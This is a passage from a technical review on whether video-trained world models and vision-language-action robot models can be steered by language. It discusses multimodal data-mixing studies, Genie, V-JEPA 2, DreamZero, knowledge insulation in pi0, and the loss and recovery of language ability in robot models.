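All these figures are extrapolated a long way from small experiments. Tong and colleagues also measured the visual loss on still images, so applying the law to video is a further extrapolation. By contrast, Khandelwal and colleagues found that vision, like text, does best when model size and data grow together. They converted each image into a sequence of symbols and trained models to predict these one by one, as a language model predicts words. Vision's greater need for data may therefore depend on how a model learns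 from images.

### Adding video or replacing text

In their main experiment, Tong and colleagues doubled the training data and roughly doubled the compute. They showed that a model can train on a lot of video without losing much language ability, provided the developer keeps the text and adds compute for the video. A developer with a fixed budget has to cut something to make room for the video.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on text mixed with captioned images and tracked the compute spent on text separately from the total. The table shows how much of each a model trained on the mix needed to predict text as well as a text-only model.

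| Multimodal tokens per text token | Compute on text, relative to text-only model | Total compute, relative to text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% less | 4.7% more |
| 0.2 | 8.5% less | 9.8% more |
| 0.3 | 10.1% less | 16.9% more |

In these runs, adding images made the models more efficient at learning language relative to the compute spent on text, but less efficient relative to total compute. These figures come from fitted curves, and reaching them may require changing the size of the model as well as the amount of data.

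This affects how to read Tong and colleagues' comparison at 10²¹ operations. They give the formula C ≈ 6ND but do not state whether D includes all tokens or only those of the kind they are measuring, nor what mixture of data the models learned from. If D includes everything and half the data was visual, the dense multimodal model predicted text better than the text-only model with only half as much compute devoted to text, which would be remarkable. If D counts only text, the multimodal model had extra compute for visual data, and the result largely repeats the experiment with 520 billion tokens. The later studies make the second reading more plausible, since they find that reducing the amount of text weakens language performance. Until someone settles what D includes, the comparison is not good evidence that video can replace text without weakening a model's language.

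Han and colleagues directly tested replacing text with images. They trained models on a trillion tokens each, varying the share of text and splitting the rest equally between images to caption and images to generate.

| Share of text | Text tokens | Perplexity | Average score on 11 language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 billion | 15.48 | 48.1% |
| 70% | 700 billion | 15.68 | 47.0% |
| 50% | 500 billion | 15.98 | 46.6% |
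| 30% | 300 billion | 16.73 | 45.0% |
| 10% | 100 billion | 19.27 | 41.9% |

Cutting text from 90% of the training data to 50% raised perplexity only slightly, because the last few hundred billion tokens of text teach a small model less than the first few hundred billion. Cutting it from 30% to 10% raised perplexity five times as much. A larger model can learn more from the same text, so serious damage would probably begin at a larger number of text tokens. The experiment used still images, and nobody has published a comparable table for video.

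A text share of about 70% did well in two of the studies. Han and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on 2 trillion tokens and found that raising the text share from 50% to 70%, while reducing the share of image-generation data, improved language scores from 52.9% to 54.3% and also improved answers about pictures. In November, Brown and colleagues compared mixtures of text and captioned images and got the best visual understanding with 70% text, though language got slightly worse. Developers who want a model that can talk about what it sees therefore have little reason to give it much less text, but those who mainly want to predict video may weigh these tradeoffs differently.

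The order of training matters as well. Khandelwal and colleagues took a mixture-of-experts model trained only on text and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of mixed data. When 40 billion of those were text, its text loss stayed close to what their formula predicted. When only 10 billion were text and the rest were images and audio, the text loss jumped and did not settle. The formula did not predict this jump, although it predicted the other eight losses in their tests to within 2.6%. It describes how kinds of data compete when a model learns them together, but here the new training seems to have overwritten what the model had already learned. So a model trained on video late can lose language ability that it might have kept if it had learned both from the start, and later training on robot actions carries a similar risk.

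### From predicting text to following instructions

These models are small by current standards. Most use between 1 and 4 billion parameters for each token, and the longest runs covered 2 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. Han and colleagues expect their main findings to hold at larger scales but warn that the point at which text and pictures begin to compete might move. It is somewhat reassuring that people still direct GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model, in ordinary language although its training data included video. But Astra also trained on a vast amount of text, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if text became scarce.

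Perplexity is also a poor measure of addressability because it averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model understands a request. If video made a model much worse at predicting one token in a hundred, such as the words that follow a negation, and raised the loss on each of those by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.01, and a perplexity of 13.3 would become 13.4. A robot that often missed the word "not" would be dangerous, but this change in perplexity is smaller than the differences between Tong and colleagues' models.

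The language benchmarks come closer to testing understanding, since a model must work out what a question means, but they don't test whether it follows instructions. Tong and colleagues measured perplexity right after pretraining, before they taught their models to follow instructions. Their demonstrations of steering predicted video with typed sentences were separate from that measurement. They later trained the text-only and multimodal models on the same questions about pictures, and the multimodal model answered better. This at least suggests that learning from pictures had not made it harder to teach the model to answer questions.

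A proper test would give a text-only model and a model also trained on video the same training in following instructions, then compare how well they adapt when a request changes. None of these studies included such a test.

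## Can a world model learned from video be steered with words?

People can already use words to tell world models trained on video which objects and events they want. Every system that allows this got its language from text, through captions, a text encoder or a complete language model that engineers attached later. There is much less evidence that such models can follow a rule with exceptions or use a reason they are given.

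### Captions

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a typed description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reports that users can move around in the world at 24 frames per second and that it stays consistent for a few minutes. Users can also add events, such as rain or the arrival of an animal, by typing them while the world is running.

Developers usually make a video generator respond to words by training it on captioned clips. A text encoder, a network already trained on text, turns each caption into a list of vectors. The generator receives those vectors while it turns noise into frames, and learns which frames tend to go with which vectors.

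Many developers then amplify the effect of the words. Tong and colleagues randomly left out the conditioning, such as a caption, 10% of the time during training, so their network learned to predict both without the caption (v₀) and with it (v_c). To generate an image, they used v₀ + 3(v_c − v₀), which triples the difference the caption makes. If the network has learned to ignore a word, its predictions are the same with or without that word, so tripling has no effect.

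Typed prompts can change events in a Genie 3 world without directing the agent that acts in it. DeepMind lists this as a limitation, along with the agent's own narrow range of actions, according to Neowin's *Google DeepMind unveils Genie 3, an AI that generates interactive virtual worlds*. DeepMind also placed SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions, inside Genie 3 and had it find objects in a virtual warehouse. The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) notes that Genie 3 was not given SIMA's goal. SIMA interpreted the instruction, and Genie 3 only simulated the results of SIMA's movements.

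DeepMind kept this division of labour in Genie 4, which it released to testers in October 2026. Users can change the weather, the camera angle or the people in a scene by typing. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, the language model Gemini can plan steps and check frames. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes a robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

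A robot can also take instructions through a text encoder without a large language model. Wang, Praveen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldDiT*, trained a small network to produce robot movements and predict parts of future camera frames. It receives instructions through a frozen text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The whole system, with 399 million parameters, completed 94.9% of its attempts at LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. That score is somewhat inflated, because the team also used 300 of the 500 episodes in each part of the benchmark to choose which version of the network to report. A high score also doesn't prove that a robot is using the words. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review evidence that some robot models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

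### Movement commands written as text

Tong and colleagues found another way for a world model to take input in words. They used recordings from robots driving around, in which each example has four camera frames, a movement and the resulting frame. The Navigation World Model, an earlier model trained on this data, received each movement as a vector of numbers through a special input. Tong and colleagues wrote the same numbers as text, so their network received movement commands in the same way as any sentence.

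The network could then also accept sentences as commands. Given four frames and the words "get out of the shadow!", it generated frames in which the camera moved out of the shadow. To do this, it had to find the shadow in the picture and a direction that led out of it. No movement command in the robot recordings mentions shadows, so it must have learned this from the rest of the training data, which paired words with pictures. Tong and colleagues showed examples but did not measure how often this works. They describe such sentences as unlike the training commands, but some of their action data came from annotated video, so it's hard to know how unfamiliar the sentences were.

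To measure how much robot data the network needed, they trained models on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share that came from the navigation recordings. A model trained with a 1% share, or 2 billion tokens, was already competitive, and larger shares helped very little. In a separate comparison, they added 50 billion tokens of other data to 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Plain video helped more than text or captioned pictures.

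These measurements concern numerical commands. In each test, the model predicted where candidate routes would lead, 120 at a time, and picked the one whose final frame looked most like a goal picture, so sentences played no part in the score. The results suggest that a network that can already predict video needs few examples to learn what movement commands do. They don't measure how much text it needs to learn the word "shadow", which it could not have learned from video without text.

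### Attaching a language model afterwards

V-JEPA 2 is a network that learned from video first and language later. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a team at Meta that included LeCun, trained it on more than a million hours of video and a million still images, without any text.

In each training step, the team hid parts of a clip. An encoder E turned the visible part x into vectors, and a predictor P predicted the vectors for the hidden parts from them. The loss was ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁, the total absolute difference between the predicted vectors and the correct ones, which E′, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, computed from the full clip y. Here Δ marks the positions of the hidden parts. Without precautions such as the slow copy, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every clip the same vectors. Because the network predicts vectors rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable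 details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

Assran and colleagues then connected the encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format of the language model's inputs. They first trained only the projector, using captioned images. They then trained the system on questions about images, and finally on captions and questions for videos.

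In a comparison using 18 million such examples and frozen encoders, the system built on V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% on seven video question-answering benchmarks, while the best system built on an encoder trained with captions averaged 49.1%. V-JEPA 2 had the advantage of having learned from video, whereas the other encoders had learned mainly from still images, and its lead was largest on questions about motion and timing. Still, the result shows that an encoder trained without language can give a language model enough visual information to answer many questions about video. With 88.5 million examples and a different language model, Llama 3.1, the V-JEPA 2 system's average rose to 59.5%.

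Attaching language late seems to take little training here, but only because Llama 3.1 had learned from trillions of tokens of text before it received anything from V-JEPA 2. The combined system also answers questions about videos, which is different from following instructions. Assran and colleagues built a separate model for controlling robots, and it did not use language.

### Goal images and learned action codes

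To build the robot model, V-JEPA 2-AC, the team froze the video encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The predictor takes the current frame and a sequence of movements, and predicts the vectors for the frame that would follow. People tell the system what to do by showing it a photograph of the desired result. It then searches for the movements a₁, …, a_T that minimise ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁, where P is the predictor, s is the arm's position, z encodes the current frame and z_g encodes the photograph. It tries 800 sequences in each of ten rounds, makes the first movement of the best one, and starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

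Assran and colleagues instructed the arm to pick up and move an object by supplying three photographs, which showed the arm holding the object, the object near its destination and the object in place. The arm succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box, in two laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive for a system with so little robot experience, but photographs are an awkward way to give instructions because someone has to arrange the finished scene before the robot can be asked to produce it. A photograph also specifies everything else in view, so the user can't indicate that the cup must move but the position of the spoon doesn't matter.

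Assran and colleagues acknowledge that specifying goals in language would often be more natural, but leave it to future work. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which trains the same kind of model on much more robot data, still uses goal images. Kadam and Parsa describe how the robot model π0.7 avoids the need for goal photographs by using a small world model to generate pictures of intermediate goals. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) instead puts V-JEPA's frozen encoder inside a robot model that takes instructions and learns to predict the encoder's vectors for what will happen next. In both cases, language reaches the robot through another part of the system.

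Another drawback of predicting vectors is that these models produce no pictures a person could look at, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out. A user who wanted to check the robot's predictions would find only lists of numbers.

Some models can be controlled through action codes that they learn during training. The best-known early example is the first Genie, which DeepMind published in 2024 and trained on unlabelled videos of platform games. One part of the network took the frames before and after a moment of play and assigned them one of eight codes. Another part was trained to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frames and the code. The earlier frames already showed the scenery, so a code was most useful when it captured what the player had done. The codes came to stand for moves such as running left or jumping, even though the training data didn't include the players'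 button presses.

A choice among eight codes carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a new user has to try each code to find out what it does. The model responds reliably to these codes but isn't addressable in language, because they have no meaning outside the model. Researchers now use the same idea mainly to train robots. According to Kadam and Parsa, LAPA, UniVLA and VLA-JEPA learn action codes from videos of people or videos from the web, and a small decoder translates the codes into robot movements. This lets a great deal of unlabeled video serve as training data, but someone still has to connect the codes to words.

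### World-action models

A world-action model (WAM) predicts future images and a robot's movements together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a WAM that a team at NVIDIA built from Wan 2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The team trained most of the network on about 500 hours of robot recordings but left Wan's text encoder frozen.

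They describe the prediction as a product of two parts. Let o be the frames so far, o′ the future frames, a the movements, q the positions of the robot's joints and c the instruction. Then

p(o′, a | o, c, q) = p(o′ | o, c, q) × p(a | o, o′, q).

The first part predicts a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. The second works out which movements would produce that video. It does not include c, so an instruction to untie a shoelace affects the movements only by changing the video. DreamZero uses one network for both parts, so words could influence the movements in other ways. But Ye and colleagues found that most failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then acted out. A person could in principle spot such a mistake by watching the prediction, although each prediction covers only 1.6 seconds and DreamZero makes about seven a second.

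Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on ten tasks that were not in its robot recordings, including ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, it averaged 39.5%. The best vision-language-action model they compared it with averaged 16.3%, although that model had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. They also tested DreamZero on a different robot arm, using 20 tasks whose verbs did not appear in the training data. It scored 49% with partial credit but completed only 22.5% of its attempts.

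The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, because their training had mostly rewarded grasping. DreamZero had a better chance with a new verb because its video generator had probably been trained on videos of people doing the same thing. But these scores don't isolate the effect of the words, since a mannequin wearing a hat already suggests taking the hat off. A smaller experiment offers better evidence that DreamZero uses the nouns in its instructions. After training on only 30 minutes of recordings from a second robot, with 11 different instructions, it could still pick out objects by name that were not in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears.

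Training on video also makes it harder to match words to the right moment. An instruction such as "put the black objects into the drawer" describes a task that may take a minute, but a training clip may show only a few seconds of it. Ye and colleagues considered a design in which the generated video usually covered only a fraction of the task. The words therefore described actions that were not yet visible, and the model became noticeably worse at following language in an internal test. They avoided this by generating the video in order, with earlier frames as context.

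When the team added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero's average on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points, so the improvement could partly be luck. If the improvement is real, instructions alone had fallen short because the model could not yet predict what doing the tasks would look like well enough to do them.

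### A video generator can read but not write

DreamZero reads instructions through a text encoder but cannot generate text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, argue that this inability holds back most world action models. A robot making tea has to remember whether it has already put the tea in the pot, and decide what to do next. A video generator would have to represent this in pictures, along with every detail of the kitchen, while a short written note could record it much more compactly. Ye and colleagues partly agree. DreamZero remembers only about six seconds, and they expect long tasks to require either a separate planner or a much longer memory.

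Yang and colleagues therefore started with a vision-language model and trained it to predict what would happen next. Their model, WLA-0, first writes the next subtask, then produces a compact set of vectors that describe how the scene should change. One attached network turns these vectors into movements, and another uses them to predict a future frame. The second network is useful mainly during training, because it forces the vectors to carry information about physical change. Engineers can switch it off while the robot is working, which helps the model respond in about 40 milliseconds.

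Yang and colleagues tested whether writing subtasks helps a robot on four simulated tasks that require it to remember what it has tried. WLA-0 succeeded in 56.5% of attempts, compared with 17.3% for a version that wasn't trained to write subtasks. On a task that involved pressing buttons, WLA-0 succeeded 74% of the time and the other version 1%. A WAM without written subtasks averaged 13.3% across the four tasks, although it did better than WLA-0 on one of them.

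The experiment supports the case for writing, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from language itself. WLA-0 also used its earlier subtasks as a memory, so the version that did not learn to write them lost that memory as well as its plans. Another form of memory might have recovered part of the difference. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task. Their results therefore show that written notes help a robot keep its place in a task it has practised, but not whether it would change what it was doing if someone told it to.

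### Do vision and language models already represent things alike?

Adding language to a video model late should be easy if video models and language models already organise the world in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they are converging on this, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis, pictures and texts are both projections of one underlying reality, so networks that learn enough from either should come to approximate that reality and therefore resemble each other.

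A common test uses about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption using a language model, then count how many items appear on both lists. If the two lists were unrelated, about 1% of the items would match by chance.

The similarity score can be inflated because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the best match. For two models with 24 and 32 layers, there are 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions 500 times, repeating the search each time, and counting only similarity that is unlikely to arise from shuffled pairs.

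The main challenge to the hypothesis is based on problems of this kind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a critique by Gröger and colleagues, and concludes that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, which becomes easier to find as models grow. Other researchers have questioned whether newer language models still become more like vision models as they improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that they do, provided the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model resembled each other much less than two vision models or two language models did. The need for good captions suggests that the models agree mostly about things a caption can describe.

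The best evidence for the hypothesis is an experiment that changed a model's behavior. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on only some of the words, approximately aligned the directions in a text-only model with those in a vision-language model. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from the text-only model and added it to the vision-language model's internal activity for one region of an image, the vision-language model named a different object there.

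If V-JEPA 2's representations differed from a language model's only by a rotation, attaching language would take little data. A rotation in d dimensions is fully determined by d − 1 independent pairs of matching directions. V-JEPA 2 represents each part of an image with 1,408 numbers, so about 1,400 words would be enough if the match were perfect, compared with the 18 million examples that Assran and colleagues used. A real match would be imperfect and need more words. The vision-language model in the experiment had also already learned from text, so the result doesn't show that the same method would work on a model trained only on video. Changing the name of an object is also a much smaller achievement than changing a prediction or a plan.

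*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied models that predict the results of actions in five simulated tasks. As the models learned, those built on different vision encoders came to represent changes in the scene more similarly, including models built on SigLIP, which had learned from captions, and MAE, which had learned from pictures alone. A model built on an older type of network did not come to resemble the others, so some of the similarity probably came from shared architecture. The study did not include a language model.

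Agreement about objects may not extend to reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models represented their inputs similarly, but were much less alike in the later processing that led to an answer. On one measure, where 1 means identical, untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so similarity can arise without learning. If language models that have read much of the same text don't reason alike, we have little basis for expecting a video model to grasp reasons and exceptions as a language model does.

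### Naming things and giving rules

"Put the cup on the shelf" names two objects and an event, which a caption could also describe in a video. "Don't use the blue cup, because it's cracked" is much harder to learn from captions. A clip of a robot choosing the red cup fits the instruction, but it also fits a robot that tends to pick red things. The reason matters because the robot should also avoid a cracked plate if it later finds one. No single clip shows whether the robot has understood the reason, and people who write captions rarely explain why something did not happen.

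Goal images have the same weakness more obviously. V-JEPA 2-AC compares the predicted end of a movement with a photograph, so it can't account for a rule about what happens along the way. If someone wants a knife moved to the other side of the table but never near a child, a safe path and a dangerous one can end in the same picture. Engineers could penalise dangerous paths, but they would need something that can recognise them. An instruction with an exception, such as "clear the table unless someone is still eating", would require a different photograph for each situation.

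Researchers have mostly tried requests that name things on these systems. Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero more than 100 free-form instructions, such as to pop a balloon or press an elevator button. A robot that can do this from a typed sentence is clearly responding to language, but these requests don't test whether it would leave the balloon alone if someone explained that it belonged to a child.

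For now, engineers mostly leave rules and reasons to a language model. Hi Robot, another system that Kadam and Parsa describe, turns open-ended requests and live corrections into simple subtasks for a separate controller. "Clear the table, but leave anything with food on it" might become "pick up the empty plate", so the controller needs to interpret only the names of things. This works when the language model can apply the exception before the arm starts moving. If a guest puts a slice of cake on the plate while the arm is reaching for it, the controller still has the same instruction, and the language model has to detect the cake in time to stop the arm.

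## Does training on robot actions overwrite a model's language ability?

Training a vision-language model only on robot movements can leave it unable to answer any questions in words. Developers can prevent most of this loss by mixing ordinary images and text into the training or by restricting which parameters the robot data can change. However, the knowledge that survives does not always influence the robot's movements.

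### Turning a vision-language model into a robot model

A VLA receives camera images, an instruction and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. It outputs a short run of movements, called an action chunk, that often lasts about a second. Most VLAs learn by imitation. People operate the robot by remote control, and the network learns to predict the movements they made.

In the simplest design, the model writes movements as text. Developers divide the range of each joint into bins and give every bin its own token, so the model can produce a movement the way it produces a sentence. An arm that needs seven numbers per step would need 350 tokens for a chunk of 50 steps. A compression method called FAST shortens these sequences, but writing them is still slow. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that π0-FAST, a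 VLA from their company, Physical Intelligence, takes about 750 milliseconds to write one second of movement.

The company's earlier model π0 avoids this delay with an action expert, a small new network that produces the whole chunk at once. The expert has 300 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the backbone, PaliGemma, and reads the backbone's internal vectors through attention. It turns random noise into movements in a few steps using flow matching, the method Tong and colleagues used to generate pictures. π0 can produce new movements ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for π0-FAST.

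### How an untrained part damages a trained one

Engineers start with a backbone that already understands language and an expert with random parameters, and they often train both together. For each parameter, training calculates a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes, and moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Let L be the error in the predicted movements, θ the backbone's parameters, and h the vectors that the expert reads from the backbone. By the chain rule,

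∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂h × ∂h/∂θ.

The factor ∂L/∂h depends on the expert's parameters. While these are still nearly random, the gradient pushes the backbone to produce whatever vectors suit a network that can't yet control a robot. The backbone uses the same parameters for language, so its language ability can deteriorate before the expert has learned anything useful.

In one demonstration, an operator told π0 to put away a spoon, and it picked up a piece of trash instead. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) hypothesizes that such errors occur because gradients from the expert, an initially untrained network attached to π0's backbone, interfere with the backbone's processing of language, so the model learns other correlations first. A comparison by Driess and colleagues supports this. They built a version in which the backbone itself generated the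 continuous movements, with only small new layers instead of the expert to convert movements into the backbone's format and back. This version followed language better than π0.

### Knowledge insulation

Freezing the backbone and training only the expert protects the model's language ability, but when Driess and colleagues tried this, the robots scored 0% at folding shirts and at putting items in a drawer. PaliGemma had not been trained on robot data, and its vectors evidently lacked information that the expert needed.

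They therefore had the backbone learn about movement by predicting FAST tokens, as π0-FAST does, while the expert learned to produce the same movements by flow matching. They also co-trained the backbone on captions, questions about images, the locations of objects, and written descriptions of what a robot should do next. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the data:

L = −Σⱼ Mⱼ log p(yⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ) + α m ‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖².

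The sum is the text term, and x₁, …, xⱼ are the tokens so far. Each y is a word token or a FAST token, and Mⱼ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to predict and 0 for the rest. In the movement term, a is the recorded chunk and ω is random noise. The expert receives a blend of the two, a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω, and its output f(a_τ) should equal ω − a. The switch m is 1 if the example contains movements and 0 if it doesn't, as with a captioned photograph, and α is the weight of the movement term.

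The insulation is a change to attention, which compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to determine how much of their values to take in. Where the expert attends to the backbone, Driess and colleagues replace the backbone's keys K and values V with sg(K) and sg(V). The stop-gradient operator sg leaves the numbers unchanged but makes training treat them as constants. The expert can still use everything in the backbone, but its errors no longer change the backbone, which learns only from the text term. Since the two terms now train separate parameters, α can be 1.

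Training with both kinds of output takes about 20% more computation, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. After training, the robot uses only the expert to produce movements.

Driess and colleagues also measured how often each robot followed its instructions. In the drawer task, set in a kitchen absent from the training data, π0 followed instructions less well than the insulated model, as did a version trained on both kinds of output but without the stop on gradients or the vision-language data. π0-FAST, which has no expert, followed them well. With co-training on vision-language data, even the version without the stop could follow language well, so co-training and insulation are partly substitutes. Co-training mattered most when the robot had to handle objects it had not seen in training.

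The team ran only ten trials per task for each model. The insulated model completed far more of the drawer task than π0 (p < 0.001), but its lead over the version without the stop was only just significant (p = 0.049). The second comparison tests insulation better, because π0 also lacked the FAST tokens and the co-training. On DROID, a set of public tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an error of 0.09.

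These experiments measured what the robots did, so they can't show whether training overwrote the model's language ability or the model stopped using it. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that the insulated model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because the scenes in its training data often make the task clear without them.

### Testing the backbone with questions

In *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested language more directly. The Xiaomi team turned Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, into a VLA with 4.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 200 million time steps of robot recordings and more than 80 million examples of images with text, sampling one vision-language example for every six from robots. They also trained a version on the robot data alone. They then tested the backbones on ten sets of questions about images, five of which appear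 here.

| Test | Original model | Robot training with vision-language data | Robot training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA (reasoning for robots) | 40.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 88.7 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 51.7 | 46.2 | 0.0 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 92.7 | 79.4 | 0.0 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 76.8 | 59.2 | 0.0 |

The co-trained model averaged 71.0 across all ten tests, compared with 76.5 for the original model. The version trained without vision-language data scored zero on every test. The co-trained model lost the most on charts and school science, which have little to do with moving objects.

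Cai and colleagues took these measurements after pretraining. To adapt the model to a particular robot, they then unfroze the whole network and trained it only on that robot's recordings, the kind of training that had reduced the other version's scores to zero. They didn't report test results from after this step, so the table doesn't show whether the robot that folded towels still had the same language ability.

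A score of exactly zero is also suspicious. Several of these tests are multiple-choice, so guessing would get roughly a quarter of the answers right. A model that scores zero has probably stopped giving answers in a recognisable form, which could happen even if it still has the knowledge.

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes its movements as tokens, and it scored zero on ten of twelve tests. On MMBench it scored 0 in English and 43.0 in Chinese, compared with 66.2 and 55.7 for the model its developers had started from. This gap between languages is hard to explain if robot training had simply erased the knowledge the questions test. Scores also vary with who does the testing. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, another VLA, MolmoAct, scored 72.0 when Cai and colleagues tested it and 2.0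 when Hancock and colleagues did. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different ways of reading its answers.

Even so, models do lose usable language, and co-training does not always prevent it. Physical Intelligence co-trained π0.5, the successor to π0, on images and text, yet the model scored zero or close to it on many tests in both studies. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) found that π0.5 correctly answered 8.2% of the questions in VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, while PaliGemma, the model it was built from, answered 53.8%. Instead of captions, π0.5 produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan". How much vision-language data developers use, and whether they keep using it until the end of training, may matter more than whether they use any.

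π0-FAST answered 9.9% of the same questions, although it had followed instructions well in Driess and colleagues' experiments. They had retrained it on their own data, so the two networks were not identical. But the contrast suggests that a robot can obey short commands like those in its training after it has lost most of its ability to discuss what it sees. Such a robot would pass a simple test of addressability and might fail as soon as someone phrased a request in an unusual way.

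### Writing movements as sentences

Hancock and colleagues argue that robot training causes forgetting because its data is very different from the text a model learned from. Their method, VLM2VLA, removes much of the difference by describing movements in words and ordinary numbers, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". Before any robot training, their base model, Gemma-3-12B, assigned much higher probability to such descriptions than to the same movements written in rare tokens.

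To make the training data, they had Google's Gemini divide existing robot recordings into steps and label each with a subtask, a rough plan of motion and the exact movements. Given an image o and an instruction c, the model writes the subtask s, the plan m and the movements a in turn:

p(a, m, s | o, c) = p(s | o, c) × p(m | s, o) × p(a | m, s, o).

The instruction appears only in the first factor, as in DreamZero's factorisation, and affects the movements through a subtask that a person can read. In practice the model writes all its subtasks at the start and keeps them fixed, so this arrangement doesn't let a user change the task partway through.

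Hancock and colleagues trained VLM2VLA with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank of 16 leaves 128,000 numbers to train rather than 16 million. Without any co-training, VLM2VLA retained more than 85% of its base model's performance on questions about images.

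VLM2VLA kept its language ability mostly because it was trained with LoRA. A second model, trained identically except that it wrote the digits of each movement with ten of Gemma's rarest tokens, retained its language about equally well. It scored 74.1 on AI2D, compared with 74.0 for VLM2VLA and 78.5 for the original model.

The two models differed much more on the robot. Hancock and colleagues asked for the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the rare-token version in 30%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The rare-token version had kept its knowledge but used it less when choosing movements. VLM2VLA's robot training had all been in English, but it also did much better than OpenVLA when asked in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi for a carrot on a table with other objects.

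The method is far from practical. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce one set of movements, and the arm could move in any direction but could not turn its gripper. OpenVLA, which had trained on far more robot data, was better at simply picking up the carrot when asked in English.

### Merging the robot model with the original

Aissi and colleagues found a way to restore language after the damage. For each matrix that the robot model and its original share, they calculate the change Δ = W_robot − W_original. They then split Δ into separate directions using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones, and choose how much of each direction to keep:

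W_merged = W_original + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

Here σₖ is the size of the change in direction k, the vectors uₖ and vₖ define that direction, and αₖ lies between 0 and 1. Setting every αₖ to 0 gives the original model, and setting every αₖ to 1 gives the robot model. The team learned about 380,000 of these coefficients and kept both models' parameters fixed. The loss rewards good captions and accurate movements, and its KL divergence terms penalise the merged model for differing from either source model.

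They tested the results on VQAv2 and on three sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO.

| Model | Correct answers on VQAv2 | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per layer | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one coefficient per direction | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST averaged equally with PaliGemma | 21.7% | 0% |
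| π0-FAST merged, one coefficient per direction | 28.9% | 71.4% |

Coarse mixtures failed because robot skill was spread thinly over many directions. When Aissi and colleagues kept only the 16 largest directions in each layer and restored the rest to the original model, the robot never succeeded. It succeeded 64% of the time with 256 directions and needed 1,024 to exceed 90%. Captions were good with just 16. They conclude that few directions are relevant to language, but we'd expect good captions anyway, because a network with so few directions kept is mostly the original model again.

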